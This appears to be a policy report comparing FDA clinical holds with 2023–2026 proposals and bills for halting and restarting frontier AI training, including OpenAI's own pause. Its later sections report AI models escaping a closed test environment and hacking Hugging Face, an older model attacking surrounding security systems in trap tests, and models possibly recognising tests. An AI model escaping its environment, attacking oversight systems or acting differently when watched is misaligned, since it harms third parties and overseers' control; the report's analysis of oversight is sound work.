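Most public counts of clinical holds come from journalists, who obtained some of them through freedom-of-information requests. The counts consistently show that FDA imposed more holds in the early 2020s than a decade earlier, but their totals differ widely. Few include a denominator, the number of trials or INDs that FDA could have put on hold.

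### Counting the holds

By March 2018, holds had risen 36 percent since 2014, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises*. That figure doesn't account for the number of trials, so it can't show whether any given trial had become more likely to be stopped. The Wall Street Journal later reported, according to *Is FDA Pressing Pause* (2024), that holds rose 66 percent from 2014 to 2021 while applications to run trials rose 43 percent. Holds per application therefore rose by about 16 percent, and most of the increase in holds reflected more research.

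The newest count that separates full from partial holds is for fiscal 2022. The drug center imposed 380 holds that year, 259 full and 121 partial, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). It imposed 234 in fiscal 2018 and 198 in fiscal 2012. These totals also come without a count of active INDs. As a rough guide, 10,223 INDs had some activity at the drug center in fiscal 2013. If the number was similar in fiscal 2022, there were about 3.7 holds for every 100 active INDs, and fewer if the number had grown.

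These figures can't be used to count conditional restarts. Some of the 121 partial holds presumably stopped one part of a program while the rest continued. Others may have replaced full holds, as happened with TKM-Ebola and Larimar's drug, and so allowed work to resume. FDA's drug center treats that change as lifting one hold and imposing another, so the same case could appear in both totals. When a sponsor writes the limits into its own protocol, as Solid and Rocket did, FDA lifts the hold completely, so the restart isn't counted as a partial hold.

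| Period | What the count covers | Holds | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2013 | New INDs at the drug center, first 30 days | 125 | 1,410 new INDs (8.9%) |
| 2014 to 2017 | Cancer products with newly submitted INDs | 75 | 956 products (7.8%) |
| Fiscal 2022 | All holds at the drug center | 380 | Not given |
| 2022 | All holds at the biologics center | 115 | Not given |
| 2022 | All FDA holds, by the Journal's count | 747 | Not given |

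The Journal's 747 is about 250 more than the two centers' combined total of 495, possibly because the Journal counted several orders on the same IND separately. The centers' figures cover slightly different 12-month periods, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Confusion over the numbers has affected the political debate. In March 2023, Representatives Brett Guthrie and Anna Eshoo wrote to the biologics center about its use of holds, citing estimates that the center was responsible for 90 percent of the FDA's holds (Rep. Guthrie's office, 2023). The center's share in 2022 was about 23 percent, according to Pink Sheet's figures.

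Holds on cell and gene therapies also fell, from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022. The field was growing, so the drop probably wasn't due to fewer trials. These therapies may still face more holds than conventional drugs. CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) describes an analysis of four years of holds, which found that a disproportionate number were on cell and gene therapy trials.

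### Why FDA stops new trials

FDA staff examined all 1,410 new INDs that the drug center received in fiscal 2013. The center put 125 on hold within 30 days. The hold rate was 11.8 percent for rare diseases (25 of 211) and 8.3 percent for other conditions (100 of 1,199). Companies submitted 60 of the INDs put on hold, and research sponsors, such as university doctors, submitted the other 65.

The staff then read the hold letters to find the reasons. Clinical problems, such as a protocol with too few safeguards, appeared in 67 cases, product quality problems in 60, and problems with animal testing in 39. Some INDs had more than one kind of problem. Among INDs with only one kind, 35 had product quality problems and 34 had clinical problems. NIH's advice to sponsors, citing FDA research, calls product quality the most common reason for a hold, but in the 2013 group that is true only of INDs with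 a single kind of problem.

Very few of these holds followed harm to a person, as expected given that most of the trials had not begun. Five of the 67 clinical cases involved a danger already seen in people. The most common quality problem was a missing or inadequate certificate of analysis, which records the test results for a batch of the drug. Seven sponsors had left out all or large parts of the manufacturing section.

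The pattern was similar for cancer drugs. Two thirds of the 75 holds in the table came before a phase 1 trial started, usually over safety, the first dose, the plan for raising the dose, or which patients could join.

The 2013 figures leave out holds on trials already under way, the holds that matter most for restarts. The drug center imposed at least 198 holds every year from fiscal 2012 to 2022, so at least 73 of its fiscal 2013 holds were outside the group that FDA staff studied. Partial holds are probably more common among the omitted holds. Bioprocess Online (2023) reports that FDA is more likely to impose a full hold on a new IND and a partial hold when a problem arises in one of several running studies.

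### How long holds last

Of the 125 new INDs on hold in fiscal 2013, FDA released 64, or 51 percent, within a year. It released 76 percent of those for rare diseases and 45 percent of those for other conditions. The holds on the 64 lasted a median of 111 days and ranged from 32 to 341 days.

The 111-day median understates how long holds lasted because it leaves out the 61 INDs that FDA did not release within the year. With them included, the median is the 63rd-shortest of 125 holds, which was the second-longest of the 64 that ended. It was at most 341 days and probably close to that. A sponsor whose new IND went on hold had about an even chance of being released within a year, and releases usually came within four months.

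Researchers also studied 33 holds on cell and gene therapies that became public between January 2020 and December 2022. FDA had lifted about 80 percent of them by the end of the study, after an average of 6.2 months. The most common trigger was an injury or death among patients, and FDA most often asked for a change to the protocol. These holds look easier to resolve than the 2013 group, but the researchers could follow the earliest ones for about three years, compared with one year for the new INDs. Many of these companies also had patients already in treatment and had spent years developing their product, so they had strong reasons to continue.

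Neither study gives separate figures for partial holds. The partial holds that companies have announced have lasted from about two months (MediLink and MacroGenics) to two years (Avidity).

FDA has 30 days to write the hold letter and 30 to answer a complete response. It could therefore take up 60 days of a median 111-day hold, more than half, without missing a deadline. In a 6.2-month hold, those 60 days would be less than a third. The rest would include the time the sponsor spent running tests, fixing its manufacturing or rewriting its protocol. Longer holds are likely to consist mostly of the sponsor's work, unless FDA rejects several responses in a row.

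Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, told Pink Sheet that some trials never come off hold after three, four or five rounds of questions, and that the questions tend to arrive just before the initial 30-day review ends. Peter Marks, then head of the biologics center, blamed inexperienced sponsors and INDs that lacked key information, though he acknowledged that his staff's workload played a part. The certificates and manufacturing sections missing in 2013 support Marks's explanation for new INDs. Scheineson may still be right about the worst cases, but only FDA has the records of how many rounds each hold took.

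### FDA's record on the 30-day deadline

FDA usually answers complete responses to clinical holds within 30 days. In fiscal 2024 it received 288 under the user-fee program and answered 263 of them, or 91 percent, on time, against a goal of 90 percent, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. The drug center's manual calls late answers rare, but about one in 12 was late across the drug and biologics centers.

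The preliminary results for fiscal 2025 were slightly worse. FDA had received 239 responses by the end of September 2025. Of those, it had answered 197 on time, 25 were overdue, and 17 were still within the deadline. If FDA answered all 17 on time, its final rate would be 89.5 percent, which it rounds to 90.

These percentages measure only whether FDA replied on time. A prompt refusal counts as a success, as does a prompt answer to a sponsor's third attempt. The tables also omit how late the overdue replies were, so a sponsor can't tell whether a missed deadline usually means a delay of days or months.

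Charlie Paterson, a consultant quoted in *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026), thought that staff losses at FDA in 2025 had led to "more conservative holds before studies even begin". If so, the number of sponsors' responses to holds should eventually have increased, but in fiscal 2025 it was 18 percent below the average for the previous five years. This is only weak evidence against his view, because a sponsor may take months to respond and many holds never get a complete response.

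Sponsors seldom fight a hold formally. In fiscal 2024 FDA issued only 16 responses in major disputes of every kind, including those unrelated to holds. Lawsuits appear to be even rarer. Regenxbio sued in November 2019 over holds, one of them partial, on its gene therapy for eye disease, arguing that FDA had not given a reasoned explanation. FDA lifted the hold two months later, though the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit was the reason.

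### What the public can see

The FDA generally won't confirm that an IND exists unless the application is already public knowledge, and its confidentiality rules bar it from discussing the deficiencies in a particular application. The public therefore learns of most individual holds from the sponsor, if at all.

Companies with publicly traded shares have the strongest reason to announce a hold. NIH advises sponsors to treat a hold as material non-public information under securities law, which means undisclosed information that could affect the share price. Universities have no shareholders to inform, and private companies can often stay silent too. Research sponsors, such as universities, accounted for more than half of the 2013 holds.

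The 33 public holds on cell and gene therapies are probably a small share of the total. The biologics center imposed 70 holds on such therapies in 2022, after several years of decline. If it imposed at least 70 in each of the two previous years, the three-year total was at least 210, and the researchers had fewer than one in six. The true share could be somewhat higher if the center counted some programs more than once.

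Holds that stay secret probably differ from the known ones. Injury or death among patients was the most common trigger for the 33 announced holds, while the 2013 letters were largely about protocols and paperwork. Some of this difference comes from comparing running trials with new ones. But a small company can hardly keep a hold secret when its only drug has just killed a patient, and it may never mention a hold over a missing certificate. Larimar, Rocket, Intellia and MacroGenics are all listed companies that chose, or felt obliged, to describe their restarts.

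Those descriptions may also be incomplete. FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) cites an internal 2015 analysis, which found that companies whose drugs FDA declined to approve did not disclose 85 percent of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. FDA reported in July 2025 that when it had called for a new trial, companies omitted that about 40 percent of the time. Nobody has published the same comparison for holds, but companies have similar reasons to soften the news, and they often announce a hold before they receive FDA's letter.

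In July 2025, FDA began publishing its refusals to approve drugs, called complete response letters, with a release of more than 200. These letters are unrelated to a sponsor's complete response to a hold. That September it posted 89 more and promised to release future ones promptly. It stopped in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug company, and posted another 14 in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026). Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that FDA seemed to have stopped again by November.

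The policy does not yet cover hold letters. In March 2026, a consumer group described releasing them as a further step that would be easier if FDA first disclosed which drugs are in testing (Center for Science in the Public Interest, 2026). FDA's October plan only encourages sponsors to reveal that an IND exists, and Studna reports that this is already public for about 96 percent of novel products. Revealing it would add little, because it is usually FDA's objections that stay secret.

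An August 2026 agreement may do more to keep companies honest in their announcements. It lets FDA share non-public information with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell investors. A company that misdescribed its hold letter would be more likely to be caught, though the public still wouldn't see the letter.

### Whether conditional restarts are safer

We can't tell from these figures whether restarting a trial under conditions is safer than keeping it stopped for longer. The drug harms no new participants while a trial is fully stopped, so a useful comparison would look at what happens after each kind of restart and what patients lose by waiting. We would need to know how many people took the drug after the restart, at what dose and for how long, and how many were seriously hurt. Companies publish some of this data for some programs, but if a sponsor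 abandons its drug during a hold, there is no restart to study.

Even complete records would be hard to interpret, because FDA doesn't choose at random which trials to restart early. It is presumably more willing to do this when it understands the problem or when patients have few alternatives. Trials restarted early might therefore have fewer injuries because their drugs were safer to begin with, or more because their patients were sicker, as in the Ebola outbreak.

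FDA could get closer to an answer with its own files. Some divisions may use partial holds more readily than others for similar problems, and FDA could compare later injuries in similar trials across those divisions. It would need about 200 restarts of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 20 to 10 percent in the share followed by another serious reaction. The drug center had 121 partial holds in one year, so FDA might collect enough cases within several years, depending on how many of those holds were really restarts.

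## Proposals for stopping and restarting AI training, 2023 to 2026

Proposals for halting AI training usually explain how to stop a run in much more detail than how to resume it. The main exception is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026 and that Congress has not passed. It would let the commerce secretary stop part of a model's development, and would require the secretary to lift the order, in whole or in part, as the danger passed.

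### Licensing plans in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, openly argued for licensing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day), according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the think tank CSIS. Developers also wrote rules for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into levels by capability. Before advancing to one level, the company had to define the next, to give its safeguards a margin of safety. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, made a similar but less explicit commitment.

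A company following such a policy might have to stop until it had written a definition or added a safeguard. But the company itself would decide when it had done enough, so in FDA terms this is a voluntary pause rather than a hold.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) described those company policies and proposed a much stricter system, modeled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer planning to use more than 10^26 FLOP would need a federal agency's authorization before it began training. In its application, the developer would specify the computing power, safety measures and data center security, and predict the model's performance at successive checkpoints, with a range of tolerance around each prediction. A board of agency officials and independent experts would examine the application.

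This is a bigger intervention than FDA makes in early drug testing, where its silence counts as permission.

Once training began, the developer would test the model at each checkpoint. Suppose it had predicted that the model would solve 30 to 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks a third of the way through training, and the model solved 70 percent. The developer would have to revise its remaining predictions. If it now expected much greater abilities, it would have to strengthen safety and security. In extreme cases the board could order a pause. Salvador gives the example of a model that already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is likely to improve substantially. The board could also pause a run if the revised predictions would probably not have won authorization.

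Salvador's account of these pauses includes no terms for resuming, but the second ground for a pause suggests one. The developer could improve its safeguards until the board would authorize a run with the revised predictions, and then resume training.

Salvador also writes that a developer could regain confidence after a surprise by predicting later results correctly or by arguing that the new abilities are no great cause for concern. A developer can't test predictions during a full pause, because a stopped run produces no new checkpoints. The board would have to allow a short stretch of training, compare the results with the predictions, and then decide on the next stretch. That would closely resemble the partial hold on Larimar's drug.

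### Why drug-style approval may fit AI poorly

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power over the drug industry, is more doubtful about copying the agency. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined approval regulation, in which the government decides whether to license a product based partly or fully on experiments the company must run. They identified four ways a simple version would fit frontier AI poorly, and each would also complicate a restart.

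- **The product is hard to define.** A drug is a particular substance made in a particular way. Developers keep training a model, connect it to new tools and build other models from it, so an order that stops "the model" has to settle which versions it covers.
- **The harms are deeply uncertain.** After one death among six patients, Rocket and FDA could at least make a rough estimate of the risk to the next three. Nobody can make even that estimate for a disaster that has never happened.
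- **The risks may spread.** A drug mostly harms the people who take it, and they have consented. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could harm people who had never used it, so limiting the number of users might not limit the number of victims.
- **Many parties share the work.** FDA deals with one sponsor per IND. One company may train a model, another may own the data center, and thousands more may adapt the result.

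Some of these problems are less serious while a model is still being trained. Before release, the developer usually has the only copies of the model and controls who can use it, so the regulator knows whom to order to stop. Uncertainty about harm is the hardest problem to avoid, because a regulator has to judge whether the danger has fallen enough for training to resume.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that governments could overcome some of the difficulties with approval by experimenting, learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests. FDA's history supports that approach, since the agency was stopping trials before it had written rules for doing so and has revised those rules several times since. An AI regulator could likewise start with a few narrow orders and revise its rules as it learned which restarts went well. The argument is weaker if the first mistake could be catastrophic,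 because FDA learned partly from trials in which patients were hurt.

### A worldwide limit on computing power

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed an international system, called a Compute Pause Button, to halt all training above a set amount of computation. The halt would depend on computation rather than on an alarming result from a capability evaluation, because testers may not know which dangers to look for. Computation is also easier to measure, and a regulator can act on it before the model becomes dangerous.

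Under the plan, chips could have built-in caps on computation or need a license to run. A global registry would track where chips went, sellers would check their customers' identities, and governments would restrict exports and production. The plan does not assume that governments are ready to agree to this or that all the hardware exists.

A worldwide limit would avoid a problem that FDA has with drug trials, which companies can often continue at foreign sites outside the IND. It would also be a partial stop by design, since smaller runs could continue everywhere, though they would not necessarily be safer.

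The halt is supposed to be temporary, but the discussion of thresholds covers what would trigger it and not what would end it. An expert panel would revise the limit regularly, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability. One suggestion is to adjust the limit when a model matches earlier performance with less computing power. That can justify lowering the limit but not raising it. Restarting larger runs would require a different test, such as evidence that developers had learned to control their existing models.

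### Voluntary reviews and a kill switch

US proposals in 2025 and early 2026 concentrated on testing finished models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a Department of Energy program that would test the most powerful models before companies could sell them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a milder version, a voluntary 30-day testing program before release, according to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. Developers can decline to take part, and the tests come after the main training, so the program gives the government no power to place or lift a hold on a training run.

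OpenAI published its own plan that month. Under the plan, federal evaluation would be mandatory before release, but the evaluator could not block a model (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Similarly, a trial under a new IND can begin if the FDA misses its deadline, but a trial already on hold cannot resume that way.

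In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, days after OpenAI disclosed a serious cyber incident. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that, under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a model that the government considered too dangerous.

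Throttling is a partial stop, and a company that can slow a system can presumably speed it up again in steps. A conditional restart also requires someone to decide what the company must show before each step.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill grew out of a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June (Roll Call, 2026). It went to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

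The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping someone develop a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

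The secretary would often learn of such a risk from an outside auditor. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the secretary, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

This is a much higher bar than the FDA faces. The FDA can hold a Phase 1 trial because the sponsor has supplied too little information to assess the risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, an alarming but inconclusive test result at a checkpoint might not justify an order, and neither would missing test results alone. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, similarly criticizes the bill for letting the government see a great deal but act only on very large dangers.

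The bill also leaves unclear how early the secretary could stop a run. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A new model that had used half that many might not qualify, even if its developer planned to go well past the threshold. A court might still allow the order, since the definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only "initiated the training" of such a model. If Congress wants the power to cover unfinished runs, it could easily write that into the definition.

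### Partial orders and restarts

An order could cover "the whole or any part" of the work. The secretary could stop further training but let the company's safety staff test the latest checkpoint, or restrict internal use to certain people. The order could also make training conditional on safeguards, for example by barring it in any data center without a specified level of security.

That last option would permit a conditional restart, because the developer could move the run to a secure data center and continue without a new government decision. The FDA's 1987 rules allowed something similar, but the agency later dropped it as unnecessary. The same objection applies to AI, though a security rule might still be useful while the secretary considered a broader restriction.

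Every order would have to state the criteria for lifting it. If a correction by the developer could remove the danger, the order would have to describe that correction. The developer could ask the secretary to lift all or part of the order, and the secretary would have 14 days to answer.

The secretary would also have to lift an order to the extent that the work no longer posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose a run stopped at 60 percent of its planned computation. If the developer showed that the run could safely continue to 70 percent, the secretary would have to allow that but could keep the rest on hold. At 70 percent the developer could test the new checkpoint and apply again. The bill doesn't mention such stages, but it would allow them.

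Requiring the secretary to lift an order as soon as the danger is no longer imminent is risky, because each small step might look safe on its own while the training run as a whole heads toward a dangerous model. FDA does not face quite the same pressure, since it can keep a higher dose on hold until it has enough information about that dose.

Unlike an FDA hold, an order would also expire automatically. The secretary would usually start with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days, and could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days. If the secretary stopped a run on June 1 and the developer requested a hearing on June 3, the secretary would have to decide by July 3. If the decision came that day, the provisional order would expire on July 10 unless a final order replaced it. A final order issued on July 8 would expire on October 6.

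The developer could then resume without having fixed anything, unless the secretary had made a new finding based on current facts and renewed the order for up to another 90 days. There is no limit on renewals. If an AI problem took as long to fix as the median hold on new INDs in fiscal 2013, probably close to 341 days, the secretary would have to renew the order three times.

Expiry protects developers from a regulator that never reconsiders its order, which is a problem with clinical holds. But it also could let a dangerous run restart because of a vacancy or a busy month at the Commerce Department. For a risk this large, it would be safer to keep the order in force until someone had reviewed it, and to protect the developer with a deadline for the review and a right to go to court.

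 The bill already has both of those protections.

An order would normally also cover later versions of the model, including any the developer made by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model, and new models trained largely on its outputs. A company could not avoid the order by renaming the model. But a developer might go back to a checkpoint saved before the problem appeared and train from there in a different way, and the result would not clearly be a modified version of the model in the order. The secretary could close that gap by naming the earlier checkpoints too. Returning to one might be a sensible condition for restarting, so it would be better to address this in the order than to leave it open to legal dispute.

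The secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with some redactions. FDA hold letters generally stay secret, so outsiders could learn more about how AI training restarted than they can about how most halted drug trials did.

| | Who can stop the work | Grounds | Partial stop | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clinical hold | Division director | Unreasonable risk, missing information and others | Yes | FDA gives permission |
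| Salvador | Board at a new federal agency | Abilities far beyond those predicted | Stronger safeguards are possible without a pause | No terms for resuming |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | International system | Computation above a limit | Yes, smaller runs continue | No test for raising the limit |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | The secretary lifts it, a court sets it aside, or it expires |

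### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals before Congress, including a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing many new duties on developers. The revised FRONTIER Act still sets no binding federal safety standards.

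Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In September, his *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had called for independent monitors inside AI companies. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, Transformer reports. That requirement would do little to control training directly, because developers normally seek approval for release after most of the training is over. But it would give them a reason to fix problems early, much as drug companies follow the FDA's advice during trials because they will eventually need its approval.

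The SAFE AI Act comes closer to controlling training itself. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline in November and a draft text on December 2. The act would give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to Jacobs' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement does not explain how such an order would end.

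Transformer reports that the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Of the measures in these bills, a growth limit is the most similar to raising a drug's dose in steps. After a halt, a regulator could let a model improve by a set amount, have the evaluators examine it, and then decide on the next increase.

A limit on what a model can do would be harder to follow than a dose limit, because a developer chooses how much to train but finds out only afterwards what the model can do, whereas a doctor knows the dose in advance. The developer might unintentionally exceed the limit between two checkpoints. Testing often and stopping well short of the limit would each reduce that problem. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, so even a law passed in January 2027 would have little effect before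 the middle of 2028.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic would give the decision to a court. In June 2026 the company called for governments to have the power to block dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Under its draft bill, which leaked in October, the government could block a model's release or use if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Those thresholds are close to FRONTIER's, but the reported power covers release and use, not training.

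The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

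A reasonable argument for involving a judge is that an order could cost a company billions of dollars, and an administration might use a safety power to punish a company it disliked. But under FRONTIER the government can act first and defend the order afterwards, whereas under this draft it would have to win in court while the danger was imminent. Restarts could also be slow, because a developer that wanted a court order loosened in stages would presumably have to return to the judge each time. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's language on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

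### The case for and against approval in advance

Supporters of an FDA for AI cite a drug disaster from 1937, before companies needed approval to sell drugs. Salvador recounts that a company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required evidence of safety before sale. Salvador argues that AI developers, like drug companies, know far more about their products than the government or the public does, and that requiring approval would force them to share that knowledge.

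The main objection is that approval delays useful products as well as dangerous ones. If a developer finished a new model every 90 days and each review took 30, customers would get every model 30 days late. Progress need not slow, because the developer could work on the next model during each review. But the delay could still matter in cybersecurity, where defenders want the best tools before attackers get them. According to Hyperdimensional, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, praised OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.5 widely when Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model.

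Approval may also favor large companies. A review that costs $5 million takes 0.5 percent of a $1 billion budget but 5 percent of a $100 million one. Salvador accepts that the process could be too burdensome for small or new firms and suggests subsidies. Another option is to exempt these firms. FRONTIER requires only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed auditor. Under the July text, regulators could raise those thresholds but could not lower them if smaller companies began to build dangerous models.

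Some critics also object on constitutional grounds. In 2024 Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called a model bill from the Center for AI Policy an "unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before it is published. In *RTFB*, Zvi dismissed this as a predictable reaction from Cato, but that doesn't answer the legal argument. An order against a training run may be easier to defend than a ban on publishing a model, because it restricts an activity inside a data center, but US courts would have to decide.

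Much of the objection about delay applies to approval before every run or release, which a power to halt training doesn't require. Like FDA with a new IND, a regulator could let developers start and intervene only when something went wrong. Most runs would then face no delay, but the regulator might act too late. Salvador wants controls from the beginning partly because thieves could steal a model during training, and no later order could get it back.

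Requiring permission is easier to justify for restarting a halted training run than for starting a new one, because someone has already found a specific danger and the delay affects one developer instead of the whole industry. FDA likewise lets a new trial begin unless it objects, but requires its permission to resume a held one.

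## Whether a smaller training run is a safer one

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its training and restarted it in stages, without a government order. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that during a test in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this kind of training, the developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

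In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) raised a second concern by announcing that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. By August 18, smaller-scale training had resumed, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company was using the smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behavior. Staff reviewed the other paused work job by job and moved safety research to more secure systems first.

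The large run restarted on August 28, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs four days later. OpenAI had delayed the large run until new safety and security requirements were in place, after which its size was no longer a reason to wait. In FDA terms, this was a voluntary pause, and the main condition for restarting was more like fixing a production line than lowering a dose.

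### The case for resuming in steps

There is still a good case for making size a condition of restarting. Training with more compute generally produces a more capable model, which can do more damage if something goes wrong. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The top score on Epoch's general index of capability has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. Better training methods account for part of that rise, but a developer that stops early will usually have a weaker model than one that continues. Developers can also measure compute during training and stop at an exact amount.

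A training run is easier to reverse than a one-time therapy like Intellia's. The developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint and delete the later ones, provided nobody has stolen a copy.

A developer can also test the same checkpoint many times, whereas Solid Biosciences planned to rely on results from only two boys. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt. The developer would miss the problem 81 percent of the time with two attempts, but only 4 percent with 30.

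This case is weakest in assuming that a less capable model will do less harm, because harm also depends on whether the model, or someone using it, does something dangerous. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set traps to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when a hacking task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so in 56 percent of tests run without its usual safeguards, while the more capable Astra never did.

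These were the company's own tests, and a capable model might recognize that it is being tested. Even so, they show why stopping training early could backfire. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behavior to work at several stages of training, including more careful grading during reinforcement learning. A developer that stopped before the later stages could end up with a model that is more inclined to cause harm, even if it is less capable of doing so.

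### What could count as a lower dose

**A cap on training compute** is the most obvious candidate, but the regulator has to decide which compute to count. Developers first train a model on text and other data, then improve it with reinforcement learning and other methods, a stage called post-training. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it put more post-training into a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A cap that covered only the first stage would have left out much of the training that made GPT-5 useful.

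A smaller model is a worse candidate for a safer run because developers can train it to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 40 percent fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and took 3 percent of the original compute to train. If a developer halted a dangerous run and distilled the latest checkpoint into a smaller model, the new model could have most of the same dangerous abilities. A size limit would therefore need to come with a ban on training with the halted model's outputs.

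**A narrower set of training tasks** might remove a cause of the danger instead of just reducing exposure to it. If the alarming result were in hacking, the developer could drop hacking exercises from the rest of the run. Models differ in their strengths. On Epoch's indexes, GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, though, and OpenAI's first warning about Astra reported advances in both. A model that never practiced hacking might still learn much of it from other coding tasks. The developer could test this by briefly training two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the hacking exercises and one without. If both improved equally at hacking, the narrower training would not be much of a safeguard.

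Some evidence supports **returning to an earlier checkpoint**. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also beat a simulated industrial control system that no previous model had beaten. With only ten attempts at each, luck could explain the difference, but the later version did better on both tests.

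Returning to an earlier checkpoint works only while the developer stays there. Repeating the same training from that checkpoint will probably produce much the same model, so the developer also needs to change the tasks, the safeguards or the security of the environment.

### Sudden gains in ability

Raising a dose in steps is safer if each step brings a modest change. The best recent evidence that steps in AI may bring larger changes comes from tests on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. The institute spent five months building it and did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run.

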